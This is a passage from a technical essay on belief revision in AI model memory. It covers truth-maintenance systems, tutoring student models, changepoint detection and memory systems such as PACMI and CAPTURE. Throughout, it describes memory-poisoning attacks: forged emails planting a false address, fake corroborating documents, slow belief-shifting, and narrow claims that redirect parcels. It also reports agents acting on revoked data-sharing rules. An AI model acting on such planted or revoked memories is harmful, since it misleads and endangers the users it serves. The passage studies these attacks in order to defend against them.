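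Simpler methods undo the most recent choice first, even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. Doyle's program leaves unrelated assumptions alone, so a contradiction about Ana's address doesn't affect what the assistant believes about her diet.

Doyle also requires that the chain of reasons never be circular. If the assistant recorded that its summary of a planted email came from that email, it therefore can't use the summary as evidence that the email is genuine.

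The backtracker can give up only assumptions and treats everything else as correct. If the assistant had stored "Ana lives in Bristol" as a plain fact, the only assumption left to give up would be that she hasn't moved, so the program would always conclude that she has. To be able to question the email later, the assistant has to record as fact only that an email with that text arrived. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern separate a report from what it describes in the same way.

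### Different repairs for a move and a forgery

Once the assistant has settled on an explanation, the justifications determine what happens to its other beliefs:

| What the assistant concludes | Lives in Bristol now | Needs a Bristol dentist | Lives in Leeds now | Lived in Leeds in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email is forged | OUT | OUT | IN | IN |
| Ana moved in March | IN | IN | OUT | IN |
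| The email is forged, but Ana also said in the chat that she moved in March | IN | IN | OUT | IN |
| Ana lives in Bristol and never lived in Leeds | IN | IN | OUT | OUT |

If the email turns out to be forged, the agent drops its beliefs about both Bristol and the dentist. It restores Leeds without anyone entering it again, because Ana's January statement is still in the record. A last-write-wins store would have overwritten that statement.

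If Ana moved, the belief about February still holds, because it requires only that she stayed in Leeds until then. A store that records dates would end the Leeds entry in March and remove that end date if the email later turned out to be forged.

If Ana also mentioned the move in the chat, the belief "lives in Bristol" has two justifications, and one is enough to keep it. The assistant still has to withdraw any belief that rested on the email alone, such as a phone number for her new landlord.

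The two repairs also leave different records of Bristol. If Ana really moves to Bristol and later to Cardiff, the assistant should remember that she once lived in Bristol, but if the email was forged, it should remember only that it once believed she did. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes a related distinction between marking a memory as invalid, which can preserve the evidence that once supported it, and deleting it, which requires removing the source, anything derived from it and any cached copies.

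The assistant may also have acted on the belief already. It can't recall a delivered parcel, but it can stop one that hasn't been sent. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark, requires agents to suspend the actions that are no longer supported, carry on with the others, and resume the suspended ones only after the cause has been repaired. It scores useful work as well as safety, because an agent that withholds every action can avoid violations without understanding which actions were affected. If the email about Bristol looks doubtful, Ana's assistant should hold the parcel but still pay her phone bill.

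### Keeping several possibilities open

Doyle's program holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To find out what would follow if the email were forged, it has to change its assumptions and work out the labels again. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by storing each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

De Kleer's system calls a set of assumptions an *environment*. The *label* of a belief lists the smallest consistent environments that support it. Suppose the assistant has the email and Ana's remark in the chat, and makes four assumptions:

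- *G*: the email is genuine.
- *C*: Ana meant what she wrote in the chat.
- *S*: Ana still lives where she did in January.
- *D*: Ana wants a dentist near her home.

The labels are then:

| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana lives in Bristol | {*G*}, {*C*} |
| Ana needs a Bristol dentist | {*G*, *D*}, {*C*, *D*} |
| Ana lives in Leeds | {*S*} |

The nogoods are {*G*, *S*} and {*C*, *S*}, because Ana can't live in both cities. To find out what survives if the email is forged, the assistant crosses out every environment that contains *G*. "Lives in Bristol" still has {*C*}, but without the chat remark its label would be empty.

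The store can also contain contradictions and still be useful. In de Kleer's example, *b* follows from assumption *A*, *d* follows from assumption *C*, and *e* needs both assumptions. If *b* and *d* turn out to contradict each other, the system loses only *e* and keeps *b* under *A* and *d* under *C*. Ana's assistant can likewise keep one set of plans for Leeds and another for Bristol, and check which decisions are the same in both. It can suggest a vegetarian recipe without knowing where she lives, but it has to find out which city she lives in before it sends a parcel.

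De Kleer developed these ideas partly through work on faulty electronic circuits. A diagnostic program assumes that each component works and predicts what an engineer should measure. If a measurement contradicts the prediction, at least one assumption behind the prediction is false. The best next measurement is the one that reveals most about the assumptions still in doubt. An assistant could choose its questions in the same way. Asking Ana where she currently lives tests both *G* and *S*, provided that Ana herself answers.

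The drawback is the number of possible combinations, since forty doubtful assumptions have more than a trillion subsets. Labels usually stay short because they list only the smallest subsets that matter, but they can still grow exponentially.

De Kleer's system was designed to find every solution to a problem, so it also doesn't record what the agent currently believes. An agent sending a parcel, however, has to settle on one address. Huang and colleagues modified the system for their tutoring program so that it marks one consistent set of assumptions as accepted for now.

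### Tutoring programs whose students changed their minds

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) discusses how a program might revise its model of someone else's beliefs. Tutoring software of the 1990s took up this problem and is the closest precedent for an assistant that remembers its user. A tutoring program keeps a *student model*, a record of what a student knows and misunderstands, which goes out of date if the teaching works.

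Kono, Ikeda and Mizoguchi (1992) noted that a student's answers may contradict each other because the student has changed their mind, or because they hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Someone who calls whales fish in one lesson and mammals in the next has probably learned something, so the program should replace the old belief. If the student keeps giving both answers, they may not have noticed the conflict, and the program should record the contradiction instead of resolving it. Kono and colleagues did this with a logic of several *worlds*, each of which can be consistent even if it contradicts the others.

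Users of an assistant can be inconsistent too. Ana may ask for short answers and then complain that they leave things out. If the assistant treats each remark as a change of mind, it will switch back and forth between short and long answers, even though both remarks describe what she wants.

*Nonmonotonic Model Inference* (Ikeda, Kono and Mizoguchi, 1993) used de Kleer's system to follow a student's changing answers. The program started by assuming that the student understood the material. To avoid asking too many questions, it predicted some answers from its current model and used the predictions as justifications. The researchers built two tutors with it, for geography and chemical reactions, and both ran in real time as long as the student's answers were consistent. When answers contradicted each other and the program had no rule of thumb for resolving the conflict, the process was "very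 expensive".

In a review of the field, *A Three-Dimensional Perspective on the Current Trends in Student Modelling*, Vassileva doubted that a program could keep a large set of beliefs consistent, or that it should, since students seem able to reason with conflicting beliefs in different frames of mind. One proposal was to require consistency only among the beliefs relevant to the current topic. Under that approach, Ana's assistant would check every belief relevant to her address before sending a parcel, and leave a contradiction about her taste in films until later.

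Huang and colleagues also dealt with the *stereotype*, a set of default assumptions about a type of user. If their program rates a student as average at some part of the programming language Lisp, it assumes the student knows the concepts an average student would know. Its observations of the individual student override these defaults. If the observations no longer fit the rating, the program moves to the nearest rating that does, which may change its ratings for related topics. An earlier system, GUMS, instead replaced a failed stereotype with a more general one, so each correction left it with fewer assumptions about the user.

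Similarly, an assistant that knows Ana is a student may assume that she has little money, is free in August and wants student discounts. When she graduates, it should reconsider these assumptions together, which it can do only if it recorded that they came from her being a student.

Later student models added time, so a program could represent what a student believed at different stages. This resolved some apparent contradictions, as dates do for Ana's two addresses. But these programs relied mainly on students' own answers. They had to distinguish learning from confusion, and their designers had no reason to suspect that somebody else was answering.

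### Following a change through an agent's memory

Language-model agents need the same mechanism for memories written in ordinary sentences. Kumiho, the memory system built on AGM, can list the conclusions that may need review after a change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, change the status of such conclusions automatically.

PACMI stores memories in a graph, with links that show which memory supports which claim and which decisions used that claim. A memory can have one of four states:

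- *Active*: the agent can use it as current.
- *Needs verification*: something it rests on has changed.
- *Historical only*: it is mainly useful for questions about the past.
- *Superseded*: newer evidence has replaced it.

When new evidence arrives, a language model judges how it relates to each old memory. If the evidence replaces a memory, PACMI marks that memory as superseded and follows its links outward. In the paper's example, an agent uses a claim about a hotel in a decision, then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the original memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification, and the decision as historical only. Other memories about hotels stay active unless they depend on the one that changed.

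Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with six memories each. For every case, they asked one question about the present, one about the past, and one that falsely assumed the old memory was still true. The table compares PACMI with a method that links related notes, modelled on an earlier system called A-MEM, and with a method that uses a language model to rewrite old memories.

| Method | All questions | False premise | Past |
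|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting old memories | 63% | 47% | 42% |
| Linked notes | 90% | 71% | 100% |
| PACMI | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Rewriting scored low on questions about the past, which supports keeping old entries. The evidence for following the links is weaker. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Most of its advantage came from a separate check for false premises, without which its score fell to 83%. Each case had only six memories, and the model's context had room for five entries, so the new evidence was usually there anyway and the model could infer its consequences. The links might matter more in a store with thousands of entries, but the study doesn't test this.

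PACMI is also designed for genuine change and would need some changes to handle tampering. It keeps a superseded memory available to answer questions about the past. That is right for the memory about Leeds if Ana has moved, but a forged claim about Bristol should not become part of her history. The software has another state that excludes a memory from retrieval entirely, but the benchmark never uses it.

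PACMI also differs from Doyle's system in how it treats a belief with several reasons. When it follows a link from a superseded memory, it marks the next memory for verification without checking whether something else supports it. If the belief that Ana moved rested on both an email and her own remark, PACMI would mark it for verification once the email was superseded, whereas Doyle's system would keep it IN because of the remark. This situation never arises in the test cases, since each has a single chain of three memories.

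### When one of several reasons goes

Language models often make a similar mistake when they have to work out the consequences of a withdrawal themselves. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten models to choose the candidate that had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. After a model had answered, they withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. In half of the cases, that candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

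All ten models answered the original question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Some of their explanations suggest they had excluded the candidate altogether instead of ignoring only the priority. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%.

The models also did badly on two tests of logical reasoning, getting only 30.9% and 28.6% right when the answer should stay the same. They had found these tests harder to begin with, scoring 63.1% and 52.7% before anything was withdrawn. A fourth test, about keeping track of changing situations, showed the opposite pattern, with the models doing slightly better when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%).

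Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Training them on examples helped much more, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of question. All ten models had open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, and most were released in 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

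An assistant with this weakness might stop believing that Ana lives in Bristol when it discovers that an email saying so was forged, even though Ana had also told it herself. An attacker could exploit this by sending an obviously fake email in support of a true belief, hoping that the assistant will discard the belief along with the email. Software that counts the remaining justifications would keep the belief, so tracking justifications is better left to such software than to the model.

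### Withdrawn beliefs that still guide action

Marking a belief as withdrawn achieves nothing if the agent keeps using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this happens with five memory systems and nine language models. They stored an old rule and its replacement, such as a policy allowing customers' personal data to go to outside vendors and a new one forbidding it. Then they asked an agent to make a decision that depended on the rule.

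The first test left out Zep because applications can't write an already revoked fact into it. The researchers wrote both rules directly into the stores of the other four systems and marked the old rule as revoked where the system allowed it. Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it above the current one. Mem0 did the same with one setting changed, though its default setting filtered out the revoked rule. With these two configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% by model, and stronger models were not reliably safer.

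The models received the text of both rules without the mark that showed which was current, so an instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. A filter that removed revoked entries before they reached the models reduced it to zero.

In a second test, the systems had to work out from ordinary text that one rule had replaced another. Graphiti recorded the replacement in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass that record on to applications. Mem0, LangMem and a fifth system, cognee, kept both rules and didn't record the replacement in any scenario.

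Checking where a memory came from doesn't help here, because the revoked rule came from the organisation itself. So an assistant that relies on a memory's origin to decide what the memory may do also has to check whether the memory is still current each time it reads it.

### What it costs to keep and find reasons

Doyle's program received each justification from the program that had made the inference. A language model that writes "Ana will need a new dentist" into a summary doesn't record its reasons, so someone has to extract them from the text. For PACMI's tests, people had supplied the links by hand. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes Tether, a system in which a language model extracts the reasons from the conversation. The model sees only a limited part of the store as it does this, so it may miss a reason that lies outside that part.

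Listing a summary's sources isn't enough either. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* points out that the list may not show how the summary depends on the evidence. If a summary of Ana's year cites forty messages and one turns out to be forged, the assistant still doesn't know which sentences to withdraw. A missing link between the forged message and a conclusion lets the assistant keep that conclusion after rejecting the message, and a spurious link makes it discard a true belief.

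*TRACE* tries to reduce spurious links in two steps. The first proposes many pairs of statements in which the later one might invalidate the earlier. The second returns to the original statements to check whether treating the earlier one as current would conflict with the later one. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one, but a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary just because both concern travel.

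Rebuilding an assistant's notes is another difficulty. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build tools, which also recompute whatever depends on a changed file, benefit from this because the rebuild is deterministic. A language model may write a different summary from the same messages, so an assistant that rewrites its notes to remove a forged address could accidentally change another detail about Ana in them.

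Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, tested whether repairing a memory is worth the effort. Two small language models listed patients' medication from intensive-care records, and Chu then revoked or replaced one of the documents. One version of the agent repaired only the memories that depended on that document. A second rebuilt its whole memory, and a third kept no memory and reread the current documents each time.

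The repair itself used a tenth to a fifth of the tokens that rebuilding did. But over the whole process, including creating and using the memory, the version with local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading. The original records were shorter than the extracted facts and summaries. When Chu extended the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer total tokens than re-reading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times, partly because the models had cut some extractions short. Re-reading only the documents relevant to the task used the fewest tokens at every length.

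Repair didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In one test, Chu doubled the strength of a drug in 13 patients' records. With re-reading, both models reported the new strength for all 13. With local repair, one reported it for nine and the other for eight, although the memory they were given always contained the new strength. When the derived memories weren't updated with the change, neither model ever reported the new strength. A follow-up with other patients found no statistically significant difference between re-reading and repair, so the advantage of re-reading is uncertain.

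An assistant can't re-read years of Ana's conversations before every parcel, but if it links each belief to the few original statements behind it, it can re-read those before doing anything important. This modest version of keeping reasons avoids rewriting every dependent memory after each change, and the original statements keep qualifiers such as "probably" that a summary might drop.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent store the source, version and reason for each claim, along with any unresolved checks. An agent that waits to verify all the support for an update avoids some damage, but it can also delay useful updates. For example, Ana's assistant might refuse to use her new address until it had checked every document that mentioned it.

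### Which assumption to give up

Truth-maintenance systems work out what follows from doubting an assumption, but not which assumption to doubt. In Ana's case, the contradiction shows only that the email is forged, which would be tampering, or that she has moved, which would be genuine change. Either conclusion removes the contradiction. When an assumed value leads to a contradiction and several alternatives are available, Doyle's program may even pick one at random.

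Huang and colleagues call this the *culprit selection problem*. In one of their examples, a tutor observes a student twice, and the second set of observations contradicts what it had concluded from the first. There are ten minimal ways to restore consistency, each of which gives up nothing the tutor could have kept. Huang and colleagues use two priorities to choose between them. General rules about how students learn take precedence over observations of one student, which leaves three options. New observations take precedence over old ones, which leaves only the option of withdrawing an observation from the first session. If several options had remained, the tutor could have asked the student.

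The second priority makes sense for a student who is learning, but it means that the latest statement wins. If Ana's assistant applied it, the forged email would override her January statement, and the assistant would work out all the consequences of a lie. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem with a guard they built to withhold outdated memories. When two conflicting memories had no dates, an early version treated the order of the search results as the order in which the memories were written. With one memory system, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. They changed the guard to keep both memories and report the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

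An attacker can also target the assumptions directly. Someone who wants Ana's assistant to forget her real move could send it a message claiming that her landlord's email was a fraud. If the assistant believes the message, its beliefs about Bristol and the dentist go OUT, along with everything else that rested on the email. The assistant therefore has to judge a reason for doubt as carefully as any other claim.

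The assistant could use the views discussed earlier to choose which assumption to give up. It could rank the assumptions, or rate each by its channel, and drop the weakest. But a forwarded email is weak evidence whether or not Ana has moved, and her January statement becomes weaker as the months pass. The assistant may need other evidence, such as whether she has recently asked about removal firms or still books a table in Leeds every Friday.

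## The view that the user's history should decide

On this view, the assistant should judge a contradiction by how well it fits what came before and after it. The weeks around a sentence saying that Ana has moved to Bristol may show whether it is true, which the sentence alone can't. If she has moved, she will soon want a dentist and a bus pass there, but if somebody planted the sentence, her life in Leeds will go on as before.

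Hossain and colleagues support this by comparing two statements that arrive on the same channel, equally long after the user last confirmed the belief they contradict. A rule that uses only the channel and the timing must treat them alike. But one may contradict a belief that the user revised last week, or repeat a switch the user has made before, while the other has no precedent in the user's history. An assistant that remembers the whole history can use these differences.

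### Working out when something changed

Statisticians use changepoint detection to find when a series of observations starts to behave differently. The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates, after each observation, how long ago the last change happened. Adams and MacKay applied it to measurements from drilling a well, daily share returns and the dates of coal-mine explosions, and it can also be applied to Ana's Friday bookings.

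The method divides the observations into runs that each follow a single pattern, and a new run starts when the pattern changes. The *run length*, *r*, is the number of observations since the last change. The *hazard rate*, *H*, is the probability that a run ends at any given step. If changes are equally likely at any time and come once in 50 observations on average, *H* is 1/50.

The agent keeps a probability, P(*r*), for every possible run length. When a new observation arrives, the agent first works out how probable that observation was, given the earlier ones in the run. Call this π(*r*). Each run then either continues or ends:

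weight of run length *r* + 1 = P(*r*) × π(*r*) × (1 − *H*)

weight of run length 0 = the sum of P(*r*) × π(*r*) × *H* over all *r*

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities. A run length of 0 means that the next observation will start a new run.

Suppose Ana has booked a table in Leeds on ten Fridays, and the assistant is sure that these form one run. It sets *H* at 0.02 and considers only two cities. If a run contains *n* Fridays, *k* of them in Bristol, it gives the next one a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being in Bristol. The old run therefore gives Bristol a probability of 1/12, and a new run, with no bookings yet, gives it 1/2. On the eleventh Friday she books in Bristol:

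- If the old run continues, the weight is 0.98 × 1/12 = 0.082.
- If a new run has begun, the weight is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.010.

The probability that her habits have changed is 0.010 divided by the total, or 11%. The table shows what happens after that.

| Bookings after the ten in Leeds | Probability that a new run has begun |
|---|---|
| Bristol | 11% |
| Bristol, Bristol | 38% |
| Bristol, Bristol, Bristol | 68% |
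| Bristol, Bristol, Bristol, Bristol | 87% |
| Bristol, Leeds | 6% |

A single Friday booking in Bristol followed by one in Leeds looks like a trip, so the assistant keeps its old belief, but four in a row in Bristol look like a move. After the fourth, the method also gives a 74% chance that the user moved just before the first. The assistant needs to know when the move happened if it has to check an address on an old form.

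Adams and MacKay assume, however, that the pattern after a change has nothing to do with the pattern before it. If Ana spends every summer in Bristol, the assistant will have to learn about Leeds from scratch each autumn. Their method also assumes that every observation is genuine, so it would treat four forged booking confirmations like four real ones.

### Why surprise alone decides nothing

A surprising observation may mean that the old belief is out of date, or it may be a one-off. Standard change-point detection often confuses the two. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and US share prices plunged for a few minutes. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, ran the standard method on the Dow Jones share index for that day, and it wrongly found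 three change points. Their version, which limits how far extreme observations can shift its estimates, found none.

But an agent that discounts every extreme observation will be slow to notice real changes. How much it should learn from a surprise depends on what usually causes surprises. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, tested whether people take this into account.

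Their 39 participants played a video game in which they placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a cannon at its centre. After some practice they could no longer see the cannon, so they had to infer its aim from where earlier balls had landed. Each person played 240 shots in each of two conditions:

- In the *changepoint* condition, the cannon usually kept its aim, but with a probability of about 0.14 per shot it turned to a random new direction and stayed there.
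- In the *oddball* condition, the aim drifted slightly from shot to shot, and 14% of the balls appeared at a random place that had nothing to do with the aim.

A ball that lands far from the shield is surprising in both conditions. The player should move the shield to it in the changepoint condition, because the next ball will probably land nearby, but should ignore it in the oddball condition.

The *learning rate* is how far the player moves the shield toward the last ball, as a fraction of the distance to it. The ideal rate depends on τ, the share of the player's uncertainty about the next ball that comes from not knowing the cannon's aim, and Ω, the probability that the last ball was one of the rare events.

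ideal rate in the changepoint condition = τ + Ω(1 − τ)

ideal rate in the oddball condition = τ(1 − Ω)

Suppose τ is 0.2. After an ordinary ball (Ω = 0), the player should move 20% of the way in both conditions. After a very surprising ball (Ω = 0.9), the player should move 92% of the way in the changepoint condition and 2% in the oddball condition.

The participants' behaviour largely matched these formulas, though more closely for some than for others. Surprise made them learn more in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition. A brain response called the P300 was larger after both kinds of surprise, but a larger P300 predicted more learning in one condition and less in the other. The response therefore seems to reflect surprise, but not whether to learn more or less from it. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*,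 Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal for both pupil dilation and an early part of the P300, in a preregistered study where people predicted colours.

In both studies, the researchers told participants which condition they were in, but nobody tells Ana's assistant whether a surprising statement is more likely to be a change or a one-off. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, tested people without this help. The paper compares the problem to a slow drive to work, which may be due to a broken-down lorry or to new roadworks. A driver can't tell which after one slow day, but a week of slow days suggests roadworks.

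Their 70 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes. The wins and losses attached to the shapes varied because their typical size shifted over time, or because of random noise. Some blocks with large shifts and others with a lot of noise had a similar range of outcomes, so people could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes. Participants learned faster when the shifts were larger, as they should, but they didn't consistently learn more slowly when there was more noise. The researchers could reproduce this behaviour by making an ideal learner's estimates of noise and change less precise, which suggests that people mistook some of the noise for change.

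A learner that recognises only one cause of surprise does worse still. In simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner with no model of noise learned faster as noise increased, and one with no model of change learned more slowly as changes increased. Both should have done the opposite. A last-write-wins memory resembles the first learner, because it treats every contradiction as a change. The ranking model of Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern resembles the second, because it assumes that the situation stays the same. A learner in the real world has to estimate noise and change together, but *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out that most earlier models estimated only one and assumed that the learner already knew the other.

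An assistant also has to consider that someone may have written the surprising statement to mislead it. A forger can make a planted claim look like a one-off or a lasting change, so the pattern of observations can't rule out tampering.

### How CAPTURE handles a new statement

Hossain and colleagues built CAPTURE, an agent that tries to account for all these causes. They describe its central component as a learned alternative to Adams and MacKay's method, one that must also judge whether the user wrote the evidence.

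A small language model first reads each message, document or tool output and extracts any claim about what the user wants. About seven in ten contain none, so Hossain and colleagues trained the model to extract nothing from those. For the rest, the model records the claim and its direction, scope, timescale, confidence and provenance. Scope is whether the claim applies everywhere or only in a named setting, and timescale is whether the user presented it as permanent or temporary.

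The claim then goes to the *authenticity gate*, a neural network that keeps a running summary of the whole history. The summary changes as time passes, so the gate processes a contradiction differently after nine days of silence than in the middle of a busy afternoon. The gate assigns a probability to each of six actions. Suppose the assistant believes Ana likes detailed answers, then reads that she wants short ones.

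| Action | When it would be right |
|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | She was being sarcastic after a long answer |
| Add a new belief | She also asked for metric units, which contradicts nothing |
| Narrow the old belief | She wants short answers only when she is in a meeting |
| Revise the old belief | She has become a manager and wants short answers from now on |
| Quarantine the claim | It came from a shared file and nothing else supports it yet |
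| Ask her | The gate can't choose between the other actions |

CAPTURE stores its beliefs in a *ledger* with three layers, which differ in how quickly the agent loses confidence in a belief that nothing confirms:

confidence = *c* × *s* × e^(−γ*d*)

Here *c* is the agent's confidence when it stored the belief, *s* is an adjustment between 0 and 1 made by the gate, γ is the layer's decay rate, and *d* is the number of days since the belief was last confirmed. The table shows the effect of the last term alone.

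| Layer | Example | Decay rate per day | Half-life | Left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Ana is an engineer | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual | She wants formal English in reports for one client | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Transient | She is looking for a birthday present | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |

The layers prevent a remark about a weekend project from replacing a belief about Ana's profession. Hossain and colleagues tried letting the system learn the three rates, but the rates all moved towards 0.08, a half-life of about nine days, and the agent followed fewer genuine changes. They therefore fixed the rates after testing several values. The simulated conversations had only 12 to 20 turns, typically several hours apart, so the rates may not suit beliefs that last for years. If seven months pass without anything to confirm where Ana lives, the decay term for that belief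 falls to 12%.

CAPTURE requires two statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session, to overwrite a stable belief. The gate must have at least 80% confidence in each statement.

A quarantined claim decays at 0.135 a day, which leaves 15% after 14 days, and CAPTURE then removes it. If another statement confirms the claim before then, the claim moves into the appropriate layer. The confirming statement must have the same scope and nearly the same meaning, and the gate must classify it as genuine. It also can't be in quarantine itself, so two doubtful claims can't release each other. In tests, 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked ended with a claim that expired in quarantine.

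To answer a question, the agent drafts eight replies and chooses one by weighing how well it suits the user against how safe it is. Nothing in the ledger can change the limit on unsafe replies. The agent then regenerates its answer with each of the main memories it cited removed in turn. If removing a memory makes no difference, the agent stops citing it as a reason, and a memory that repeatedly makes no difference becomes less likely to come up again. This check adds about a second to each reply.

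### A real change has to wait

CAPTURE's rule protects a stable belief from a forger, but it also delays genuine updates from the user. Suppose Ana, whose stored address is in Leeds, tells her assistant on Monday that she now lives in Bristol. The old address stays in the stable layer until she mentions the new one again, so Tuesday's parcel may go to Leeds unless the assistant asks her first.

Some delay is unavoidable for any agent that wants to avoid false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a lower limit on the average delay, which holds when false alarms are rare:

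average delay ≥ |ln α| / *D*

Here α is the rate of false alarms per observation. *D*, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how clearly an observation after the change differs, on average, from those before it.

If a channel names Bristol as Ana's home 10% of the time before she moves and 90% afterwards, *D* is 1.76. If the assistant accepts one false alarm per 1,000 statements, it needs about four statements on average to detect the move. On a weaker channel, which names Bristol 40% of the time before the move and 60% afterwards, *D* is 0.08 and the assistant needs about 85 statements.

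Under the formula, reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the delay, from four statements to eight on the better channel. If Ana often talks about where she lives, her assistant can be that strict without waiting long. But she may mention a new address only once or twice a year, in which case even four statements would take too long to collect.

The assistant can shorten the wait by using indirect evidence. Someone who has moved asks about broadband, council tax and the nearest vet, and each question is further evidence of the move. CAPTURE's gate can use such hints, since it reads the whole history. But a quarantined claim needs confirmation from a statement with nearly the same meaning, and a question about broadband in Bristol probably wouldn't qualify. Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were ones that users had only hinted at.

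The 14-day limit causes a similar problem for honest sources that write rarely. If Ana's new landlord emails her once a month, each email about the flat in Bristol will expire before the next one arrives. CAPTURE keeps expired claims in a log, but only an explicit correction from the user can restore one. A longer limit would help the landlord but also give a forger more time to send a second email.

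### A patient attacker

An attacker can also lengthen the delay by making *D* small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an attacker who knows how many false alarms a detector allows can choose a shift so slight that detecting it takes about as long as the usual wait for a false alarm.

Hossain and colleagues found that in 21% of the successful attacks on CAPTURE, the attacker repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns, and the agent took it for a gradual change of mind. They don't claim to have solved this problem. In their simulations, a genuine gradual change shows up in three to five pieces of evidence, and an attacker can easily supply as many.

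Tastes are easier to shift this way than facts such as where someone lives, which don't change by degrees. But a forger can invent the events that lead up to a move. One document might mention that Ana had a job interview in Bristol, a later one that she viewed a flat there, and a third that she has booked a removal van. None of these contradicts the belief that she lives in Leeds, so the assistant may accept them all. When the forger then writes that she has moved, the claim fits her recorded history. An assistant that relies on history therefore needs to know who wrote the supporting evidence as much as who wrote the claim itself.

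An attacker can also release a claim from quarantine with the kind of false corroboration that Louck describes. CAPTURE doesn't require a confirming statement to come from an independent source, so an attacker who controls two documents could use the second to confirm the first, if the gate judges the second to be genuine. Requiring independent sources would make this harder, but more of the honest claims would then expire unconfirmed.

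A belief can drift even without an attacker. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps rewriting its own summaries can turn a mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wants. "Ana prefers trains" might become "Ana avoids flying" and then "Ana refuses to fly". Each version is close to the previous one, so comparing only neighbouring versions doesn't reveal the drift.

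The paper proposes comparing the agent's current memory with a reference record that the agent doesn't rewrite. The agent converts both into numerical representations of their meaning and treats the distance between them as an estimate of drift. This could also expose a patient attacker, since many small steps add up to a large distance. But a user whose tastes really have changed will be just as far from the original record. A large distance is a reason for the agent to review the steps in between and where they came from, but the agent can't tell from the distance alone whether the change was genuine.

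An assistant that relies on history is also easier for attackers to deceive in a user's first few days. A new user has no history, so the assistant has nothing to check the first claim about their home against. If that claim is forged and reaches the stable layer, the rule against hasty overwriting will protect it, and the user will have to correct it two or three times.

### Storing a claim as true in one setting

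Many apparent changes of mind are differences between settings, such as Ana's request for short answers in meetings. If the agent records that the request applies only to meetings, it can keep its belief that she usually likes detail. This also limits the harm from a wrong decision, because a false belief about meetings doesn't affect the agent's other beliefs about her preferences.

A memory that can only replace entries can't narrow a belief to the setting where it holds. When simulated users behaved differently in different settings, CAPTURE narrowed the belief 71% of the time, while a comparison system based on supersession did the equivalent 4% of the time. Narrowing also suits a user who alternates between two homes, because the assistant can keep a belief about each without relearning one whenever she returns.

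However, storing a limit doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, and then professional tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. The memories led all eight models to choose worse settings when they used a tool, at rates of 38–83%, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. Instructions in the prompt and filters that screened out irrelevant memories helped only partly. If Ana is careful with money on holiday, her assistant might book the cheapest and slowest courier for her employer, even with a note that the preference applies only to holidays.

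Narrow claims can also be useful to an attacker, who could write that Ana wants this month's parcels sent to an office in Bristol. This doesn't contradict the belief that she lives in Leeds, so the assistant may add it without comparing it with anything. The attacker could then redirect the parcels without convincing the assistant that she has moved.

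## How well genuine change and tampering can be told apart

An assistant can separate genuine changes from planted claims only if the two differ in some way, such as channel, timing or fit with the user's history. A forger can imitate these features, and the closer the imitation, the more mistakes the assistant will make, whatever rule it follows. Hossain and colleagues use standard decision theory to prove a lower limit on these mistakes, and they estimate it from simulated conversations.

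### A limit on the two errors

Suppose Ana's assistant uses only two facts to decide whether to believe a statement that contradicts one of its beliefs: which channel the statement came through, and whether Ana has confirmed the old belief in the past month. The table gives invented figures for how often each of the four combinations occurs.

| What the assistant knows | Share of genuine changes | Share of planted claims | Difference |
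|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, old belief confirmed recently | 30% | 10% | +20 |
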